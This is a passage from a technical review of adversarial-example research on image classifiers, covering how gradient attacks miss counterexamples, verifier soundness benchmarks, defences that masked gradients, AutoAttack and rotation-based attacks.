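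Carlini and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture that first-order attacks are universal, but in many tasks the attack did much worse than its average, and the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For one image of a 9, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% across the wrong classes.

In these cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent helped little, but a small step toward the true nearest example was enough to make the descent converge to it. A better basin therefore began close to the original image, but random steps rarely led into it.

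An average gap of 11.6% is compatible with many misses at a fixed ε. Suppose the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.106 and the nearest one is about 11% closer, at 0.094. At ε = 0.1 the attack fails, even though an adversarial example exists. The comparison with PGD is loose, because Carlini and colleagues used a different attack and aimed at chosen classes, but it fits the concentration of PGD's misses near ε.

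The same experiment gives evidence on whether an imperfect search is good enough for training. In the 35 ℓ∞ tasks that Reluplex finished on both networks, training with PGD raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a gain that no later attack can undo. The attack's average gap was about the same on both networks, 12.3% without adversarial training and 11.2% with it, so there was no sign that training had merely made adversarial examples harder for gradient searches to find. In 7 of the 35 tasks, however, training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

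### Searching on-off patterns instead of pixels

For many images, attacks find no adversarial example, but verifiers can't prove that none exists. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, which was designed for these cases. It searches the on-off patterns of the units, as a verifier does, but tries to find an adversarial example quickly instead of excluding every pattern.

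The attack minimises the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. A negative margin means success. Two searches run in parallel:

1. The top-down search splits on eight units at a time, which divides each group of patterns into 256 smaller groups. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin for each group. BaB-Attack discards groups with a positive bound, since they cannot contain an adversarial example, and samples from the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds. It passes promising groups to a mixed-integer solver.
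2. The bottom-up search starts from near misses, which are changes found by PGD or by the search itself that almost flip the prediction. It keeps the on-off settings on which the near misses agree and frees those on which they differ. The solver then looks for the best change among the patterns that remain possible.

The top-down search can also use the near misses by fixing the units that have the same state in all of them. These shortcuts make BaB-Attack faster, but it cannot guarantee finding an adversarial example whenever one exists, because it may skip a group that contains one.

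Zhang and colleagues first attacked all 10,000 test images per network with two strong versions of PGD, MultiTargeted and one using Tashiro and colleagues' diversified starts, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They also ran AutoAttack and tried to prove the surviving images robust with α,β-CROWN. They classed an image as hard if every attack failed and α,β-CROWN could not prove it robust.

| Network | ε | Fooled by the earlier attacks | Proved robust | Hard images | Fooled by a general solver | Fooled by BaB-Attack |
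|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

With a limit of one hour per image, BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 43% of the hard images on network A and 0.4% to 5% on the other networks. On network B, successful runs averaged under three minutes, compared with 37 minutes for the general mixed-integer solver.

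The table also bounds the share of attackable images that the earlier attacks missed. For network A, they missed at least 20 of 1,596, or 1.3%. If all 47 hard images are vulnerable, they missed 2.9%. For network E, the same calculation gives a range of 0.3% to 31%, which is too wide to show whether thorough gradient search is nearly perfect on that network.

Other ways of searching the pixels did little better. Square Attack, with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, fooled network A on 4 of the 47 hard images and network B on 3 of 616. It fooled none of the CIFAR-10 networks on any hard image.

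On network B, the guided top-down search alone fooled the network on 6 hard images. Adding the bottom-up search raised this to 31, and the complete method reached 32. The bottom-up search is a kind of local search, since it improves one candidate by examining its neighbours. But these neighbours are on-off patterns, and the solver can compare many at once, so a dip in the loss between two patterns does not stop the search. Zhang and colleagues found that rerunning PGD from the same near misses did not help.

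On images from networks A, B, E and F where every attack failed, the smallest margins reached by BaB-Attack were noticeably smaller than those reached by the other attacks. So even 500 restarts of 1,000 steps did not reach the smallest attainable margin on these images, whether or not an adversarial example exists.

### Two networks checked twice

Zhang and colleagues also tested two CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues had studied four years earlier. Both came from training on an upper bound, known as certified training. The clean accuracies and values of ε agree, so the results can be set side by side. The table gives the number of correctly classified images on which each search found an adversarial example:

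| Search | Convolutional network, ε = 2/255 | Residual network, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | 909 | 359 |
| Mixed-integer solver, 20 minutes per image | 1,070 | 436 |
| Strong PGD versions and AutoAttack | 1,071 | 463 |
| Images still open after the later attacks and α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |

Tjeng and colleagues' PGD missed 15% of the attackable images on the convolutional network and about 22% on the residual network. The later attacks missed none on the convolutional network and at most one on the residual network. A heavier gradient search can thus find most of what a light one misses, at least on networks that certified training has made easy to analyse.

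The later attacks also outperformed the exact solver on the residual network, because the solver's guarantee holds only if it finishes. On the MNIST network with 4,804 units at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' program also ran out of time when it used the free solver GLPK. It proved an error of only 3.50%, less than the 4.11% that PGD found. With the commercial solver Gurobi, it found the exact error of 4.38%.

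When both attacks and proofs fail on an image, it cannot be assumed to be either robust or vulnerable. Tjeng and colleagues' solver ran out of time on 36 images for the convolutional network and 31 for the residual one. The later totals imply that about 35 of the 36 were robust, but that at least 27 of the 31 were vulnerable.

### Planted adversarial examples

In the experiments above, researchers had to discover which images were vulnerable. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, instead planted adversarial examples in advance and trained networks to hide them. They wanted to catch faulty verifiers, which might claim to have proved robustness where a counterexample exists.

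For half of the inputs, they drew a random change that moved each coordinate by between rε and ε, with r below 1, and chose a random wrong class. One part of the training loss planted an error by training the network to predict that class at the changed input. The other part was the ordinary adversarial training loss, meant to remove any other errors nearby.

These aims conflict, and two adjustments made the training work:

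- The loss for the planted point stopped rewarding the network once the wrong class led by a set margin. A larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find, presumably because it raised the loss around it as well.
- The network trained on the adversarial changes from several recent epochs at once. With only the newest change, correcting one error tended to bring back earlier ones, and training struggled to converge.

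Zhou and colleagues then ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted counterexample it found. The final collection has 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks, which include convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches).

The collection proves that a trained network can have adversarial examples that a strong gradient search misses, and that adversarial training can help to hide them. It gives no estimate of how often this happens by accident, because the networks were deliberately trained to have such points and only the successes were kept. Training them was difficult, which is mild evidence that ordinary training would not often produce such points, but this is an inference and not one of the paper's results.

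### The reliability of exact answers

SoundnessBench exposed errors in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, so even an exact method can give a wrong answer because of a programming mistake. In a 2023 competition, Marabou returned "verified" for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, and the organisers later traced these results to a problem with an external solver. The other competitors had found no counterexamples, so comparing the tools' results could not reveal the error.

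The α,β-CROWN team later submitted a version of the benchmark to the annual verification competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that version has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on fast bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses a mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues have also built BaB-Attack into it. The ranking compares tools with one another, so it does not measure how often gradient attacks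 miss counterexamples.

The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample. A verifier's calculations usually assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another "disproved" it with a point just outside the perturbation set.

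Since 2026, a counterexample's input must respect the limits exactly. If the network's output meets the conditions for a counterexample only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the result does not count against a competing proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still decide the most extreme borderline cases. Rounding matters little for counts of hundreds of missed images, but it could explain a difference of one or two images between methods.

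### Global optimisers

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared seven methods designed to escape local maxima, including a genetic algorithm and several forms of differential evolution. Each method keeps a population of 500 candidate changes to the input and combines or mutates the better ones. The methods had access to the network's output probabilities but not its gradients.

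On CIFAR-10, hardly any attack succeeded at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.2, which lets each pixel change by up to a fifth of its range, the genetic algorithm's success rate reached 97% in its best setting. The gradient-based and other attacks of Zhang and colleagues fooled network F, which their appendix describes as trained without a defence, on 67% of correctly classified images at ε = 2/255, or about 0.008. The networks differ, but the contrast suggests that losing the gradient weakens an attack far more than searching with a population strengthens it. Even a large population explores very few directions when an image has thousands of pixels.

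The study gives little evidence of how far local search falls short, because it includes neither PGD nor any problem with a known optimum. Its argument that the attack problem has many local optima is also weak. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a search that increases the values of randomly chosen pixels until the prediction changes, then shrinks each increase as far as possible. Different random seeds produced different final perturbations, which they attribute to separate optima.

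That search can end in different places even on a linear classifier. Suppose two pixels have equal weight and the prediction changes when their increases add up to 1. One run may stop at 0.5 and 0.5 and another at 0.7 and 0.3, because reducing either increase alone would undo the change in prediction. With two classes, a linear classifier's loss has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the different endpoints come from the stopping rule. Mądry and colleagues continued their restarts until the loss stopped rising, so their results are much better evidence of separate maxima.

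### From small networks to large ones

The networks for which the verifier settled every image are unusual in ways that affect both the attack and the proof. Certified training encourages networks to have few undecided units, which lets a verifier finish quickly and also means the network has few bends within the perturbation set. In the residual network above, only about 1,900 of 107,496 units were undecided for a typical image. It is risky to assume that strong gradient attacks also find nearly all vulnerable images on networks whose training did not favour verification, such as network E, where 914 images remained unresolved.

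However, having few undecided units does not guarantee an easy search. In the four MNIST networks, the average number of undecided units rose only about 40% between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, from 121 to 173, but the share of attackable images that PGD missed roughly quadrupled. The effect of the undecided units evidently matters as well as their number.

One can also make a network easier to verify after training. Tjeng and colleagues started with an MNIST network of 500 hidden units. The solver could not decide 16% of the images, so the network's true error at ε = 0.1 was between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero and rescaled the rest. The error on clean images barely changed, and the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the two networks have similar adversarial examples, the original was robust on most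 of the undecided images. But removing weights could also have removed some adversarial examples, so this is indirect evidence.

Network size itself could help or hinder gradient search. Wide networks with random weights are nearly linear over the distance an attack needs, which makes the search easier. But a larger trained network has more units that could form isolated peaks, and no exact method can yet check how often they do.

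Carlini and colleagues argue that small-scale proofs can at least expose bad defences, since a defence that fails on a large data set is also likely to fail on a small one. Wong and colleagues' FGSM training with random starts, a single-step method, is a counterexample. It passed an exact check on a small MNIST network but collapsed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255.

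## Defences that made gradient attacks fail

Zhou and colleagues trained networks to hide adversarial examples on purpose. Several published defences have also hidden them, and their inventors mistook the failure of gradient attacks for robustness. In March 2018, adversarial logit pairing seemed to give ImageNet classifiers by far the best protection yet against such attacks. By July, a longer search had reduced a released model's accuracy to below 1%.

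### Adversarial logit pairing

Logits are the scores a network gives to each class before converting the scores to probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Their loss included an extra penalty that grows with the difference between an image's logits and those of its attacked version. The penalty was meant to teach the network that the two images are versions of one picture, whereas ordinary adversarial training only teaches it that they belong to the same class.

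They tested the ImageNet networks with targeted attacks, which have to produce a wrong class chosen in advance. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed just by making the network confuse two similar breeds of dog. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to ε = 16/255, but they took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255, which is too few to cross the whole allowed range. Accuracy under the strongest of these attacks was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

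Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two randomly chosen clean images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, not far below the 93.2% of adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved the methods robust and that later attacks might be more successful.

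### More steps and more restarts

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model released by Kannan and colleagues. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered the model's accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

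The comparison with 27.9% is only approximate. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but explained that their published figures came from models they had not released. The released model also differed from the method they mainly recommended, because its classification loss was computed only on clean images.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method more broadly. They attacked another released model, fine-tuned on a smaller data set called Tiny ImageNet, and trained their own networks with the cheaper methods. They first looked for a better step size and number of steps, then added restarts. Each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 test images:

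| Network | Usual PGD | More and larger steps | The same with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (released model) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

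The attack on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (ε = 16/255) went from 10 steps of size 2/255 to 400 steps of size 4/255, and then to 100 restarts. On MNIST (ε = 0.3), it went from 40 steps of size 0.01 to 200 steps of size about 0.2, and then to 10,000 restarts.

The two methods that take little compute provided almost no protection. Adversarial logit pairing did better, and on MNIST it matched adversarial training even though its classification loss again covered only clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the penalty to training on half clean and half attacked images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all the training images were attacked, the penalty made almost no difference (16.3% without it, 16.5% with it).

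A weak attack can also rank two defences in the wrong order. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues added the penalty to full adversarial training. Under the usual PGD attack, the network with the penalty looked better, with 96.6% accuracy compared with 95.2% without it. After 10,000 restarts it was worse, at 85.7% compared with 88.0%.

### The plotted loss surfaces

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through each image, using the sign of the gradient as one direction and random signs as the other. Around some images, logit pairing had lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface bumpier. PGD still succeeded, but it needed more steps than on an ordinary network.

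Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions and found many local maxima on the MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing. They also recorded the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs for individual images. For some images, only runs with a good starting point passed 2.30, the loss above which a ten-class network is certain to be wrong. On Mądry and colleagues' networks, the final losses had formed narrow clusters, so this clustering depends on how the network was trained.

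Two-dimensional plots of the loss surface are suggestive at best, since they cover only two of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions. The MNIST network trained with adversarial logit pairing had an odd-looking surface, with a local maximum at the unchanged image, but it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack.

### Seven of nine defences

Other defences had the same problem as logit pairing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than by what the network learned. The three researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other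 two defences were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three mechanisms that make gradient attacks fail. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect, often because part of the defence is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

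Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the network's output with the real encoding but replaces the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. BPDA reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding from 80% to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The inner search used to train the defence had been too weak, and the network had not learned to resist a stronger search.

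Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. The defence's inventors attacked a small, fixed set of draws and reported 32.8% accuracy. They considered it computationally impossible to attack more draws. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over fresh draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

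Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. PixelDefend creates such a chain by using a generative model to clean up each image before classification. An attack that used BPDA in place of the full chain reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

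Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. They searched over the generator's inputs and found adversarial examples among the images it can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, but the real one finds its replacement by gradient descent, and this imperfect search altered the adversarial examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

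### When restarts help

If PGD stops at a true local maximum, the gradient is correct and a restart may land in a better basin.

On a flat stretch, restarts amount to guessing, because a run succeeds only if its random starting point is already an adversarial example.

When the gradient is noisy, restarting the attack does not make its steps more reliable. Suppose the true slope along one coordinate is 0.1 and the defence's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign about 54% of the time, while the average of 100 gradients has it about 84% of the time. Averaging therefore helps the search more than restarting does. Neither corrects a gradient that is consistently wrong, so that case needs a different method, such as BPDA.

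The results on logit pairing suggest that the main obstacle was true local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network because it estimates the slope from the network's outputs at random nearby points. The MNIST network with clean logit pairing had 44.8% accuracy after one SPSA run, 29.1% after one long PGD run, and 4.1% after 10,000 PGD runs. If wrong gradients had been the main problem, we would expect SPSA to beat the single PGD run.

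### How cross-entropy saturates

The loss can also go flat because the network is very confident. Let z_i be the score of class i, p_i its probability and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient in this expression is close to 0. PGD with an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so it works even when the gradient is tiny. It fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

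Consider a network with one input coordinate δ and three classes. The correct class has the score 10 − 10δ, and the wrong classes have the scores 5 + 10δ and 0. The network errs when δ exceeds 0.25. Multiplying all three scores by 30 changes no decision, but it changes what a search sees at δ = 0:

| Quantity at δ = 0 | Original scores | Scores multiplied by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10, 5, 0 | 300, 150, 0 |
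| Probability of the second class | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| Slope of the cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0 after rounding |
| Slope of the margin loss | 20 | 600 |
| Slope of the DLR loss | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. PGD on the cross-entropy therefore doesn't move, although an adversarial example lies a short distance to the right. The margin loss still has a slope because it compares the scores directly, without converting them into probabilities.

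The last row shows the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein introduced:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Across the networks tested, the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

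One of these networks shows how much saturation can weaken an attack. It classified 81.30% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective on this network. The network's inventors had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so their evaluation had not missed the problem.

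### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody has to tune for each new defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
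4. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the network.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, to explore widely. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size was not reduced there.

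Croce and Hein re-tested 49 networks from recent papers on deterministic defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that from a search with 180 restarts, which took much more computation. They also re-tested nine randomised defences, and accuracy fell for all of them, by more than 10 points for seven.

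The individual attacks often disagreed widely. These examples give the accuracy that each one left:

| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy (CIFAR-10) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
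| k-winners-take-all (CIFAR-10) | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results and the gradient-free search was weaker, as one would expect if the gradients are useful. For the first two defences, changing the loss made the most difference. For k-winners-take-all, which makes the network's output discontinuous, FAB found no adversarial examples and the gradient-free search was the strongest attack.

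The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. On every network tested, accuracy under this attack was within 12 points of accuracy under the best attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

Several defences reported to beat Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training turned out to be considerably less robust in the re-test. The most robust networks almost all used variations of adversarial training, often with additional data.

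### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a problem with the search:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 points, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
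- A larger ε does not lead to more successes.

A search that does worse than it should, given its advantages or the freedom it has, is a warning that the attack may be failing. In the thermometer paper, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%.

A step size of 2ε was a poor choice for ordinary PGD on most networks, but it was the best choice on several of the defences where PGD beat Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the loss unsuitable for gradient search, so that such large steps work as a kind of informed random search.

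A defence can be weak without showing most of these signs. Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet network had 46.7% accuracy under transferred attacks and 27.9% under attacks with full access, and full-access attacks normally lower accuracy more. Testing with more attack steps revealed the released model's weakness, because its accuracy kept falling as the number of steps grew.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

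AutoAttack has become the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses it to standardise results, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard for ε = 8/255, from papers published between 2018 and 2024.

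In *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's organisers invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. They want to prevent researchers from building defences that withstand only AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

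*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others. The checklist includes using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks and checking that they have converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it cannot be adaptive because it is a fixed set of attacks.

Some researchers rely on Square Attack to cover this gap. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack. That is reasonable for a variant of adversarial training, but Croce and Hein's tests include a counterexample. Under AutoAttack, k-winners-take-all kept 18.50% accuracy. When they ran Square Attack alone with 10,000 queries and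 10 restarts, accuracy on 500 images was 8.0%. The standard version of AutoAttack showed that the defence was weak but still overstated its accuracy by roughly ten points.

Saturation can also defeat parts of AutoAttack on networks that read ballots. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies two-class networks that often give one class a probability of exactly 1. On two architectures the gradients were zero, and on a third the success of Auto-PGD did not rise steadily with ε. The paper traces the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic and overcomes it with a modified DLR loss. The original DLR loss requires at least three classes because its denominator includes the third-highest score.

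Defences that process the image before classifying it still need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct the image to remove the attacker's change. One uses a compression model called Hyperprior, and its robust accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little accuracy. Attacks that used this second defence's true gradients were the strongest or nearly so, which is evidence against gradient masking, although at ε = 16/255 an approximate gradient sometimes worked better.

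A training method can also interfere with gradient attacks without making the network robust. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with ordinary ones. When neither network had adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 3.04% for the reinforcement-learning network and 3.48% for the ordinary one.

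Some papers don't run the full AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images to save computation, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduces nearly all undefended networks to below 10% accuracy. A weaker attack is reasonable for ranking undefended networks, but not for showing that a defended network is robust.

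Newer tools check the attack's search. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens networks before the main evaluation, partly by comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't and flagging large discrepancies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks gradient attacks by how close they come to the smallest possible adversarial change within a fixed number of passes through the network. For large networks nobody can compute that smallest change exactly, so even the top-ranked attack may find only much larger ones. On smaller networks, Zhang and colleagues' search over on-off patterns found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

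## Rotations, translations and sparse changes

Logit pairing and thermometer encoding made gradient attacks fail by changing the network, but gradient search can also fail on an undefended network when the attacker is allowed a different kind of change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters nearly every pixel, but three numbers describe any combination of a rotation and a shift. Gradient search over those three numbers misses most of the adversarial examples that a simple grid search finds.

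### Three searches over rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by roughly 10% of its size in each direction. This means up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The transformed image varies continuously with the angle and the two shifts, because interpolation fills in values between pixel positions. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to the three parameters. They compared three searches:

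- The first-order search starts from a random setting and takes 200 gradient steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- The grid search tries 5 values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings.

The table gives the accuracy that each search left. "Augmented" networks saw random rotations and shifts from the same range during training.

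| Search | MNIST | MNIST, augmented | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged images) | 99.31% | 99.53% | 92.62% | 90.02% | 75.96% | 65.96% |
| One random setting | 94.23% | 99.35% | 60.93% | 90.92% | 63.39% | 68.60% |
| First-order | 79.84% | 98.78% | 62.69% | 85.92% | 63.12% | 66.05% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 98.33% | 20.13% | 79.92% | 47.83% | 50.62% |
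| Grid | 26.02% | 95.79% | 2.80% | 58.92% | 31.42% | 32.90% |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on every network. On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the gradient steps did about as well as a single random guess. The gradient search had enough steps, since 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range, could carry the parameter across that range twice.

The first-order search can also rank networks wrongly. Under this search, an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 81.23% accuracy, slightly more than the standard network. Under the grid search, its accuracy was 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the standard network.

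The grid needs 775 forward passes per image, while the first-order search needs 200 forward and 200 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the first-order search is equivalent to 600 forward passes, so the grid takes only about 30% more compute.

Even so, the grid gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Its angles are 2° apart, and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network often lie in several separate ranges, so some may fall between grid points.

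### The role of the number of parameters

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the horizontal shift, and saw many low local maxima. The MNIST plots had fewer of these but contained large flat regions. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having so few parameters makes the local maxima a serious obstacle.

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and its rotated and shifted versions form a three-dimensional surface in that space. The rate at which the loss changes with the angle is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the rate at which that pixel changes as the image turns. These products can cancel even when the individual gradients are large. A search over rotations and shifts stops when this sum and the matching sums for horizontal and vertical shifts are all zero, but an attacker who can change pixels individually could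 still raise the loss from the same image.

More parameters do not guarantee an escape from local maxima. On a sum of 784 copies of the one-coordinate function, each with its own coordinate, gradient ascent gets stuck in each coordinate separately. Extra coordinates help only if changing one of them lets the ascent get past a local maximum in another. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because rotations and pixel changes could also differ in how jagged the loss is along any single direction.

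Having few parameters certainly helps grid search, because a grid with five values for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would have about 10⁵⁴⁸ points.

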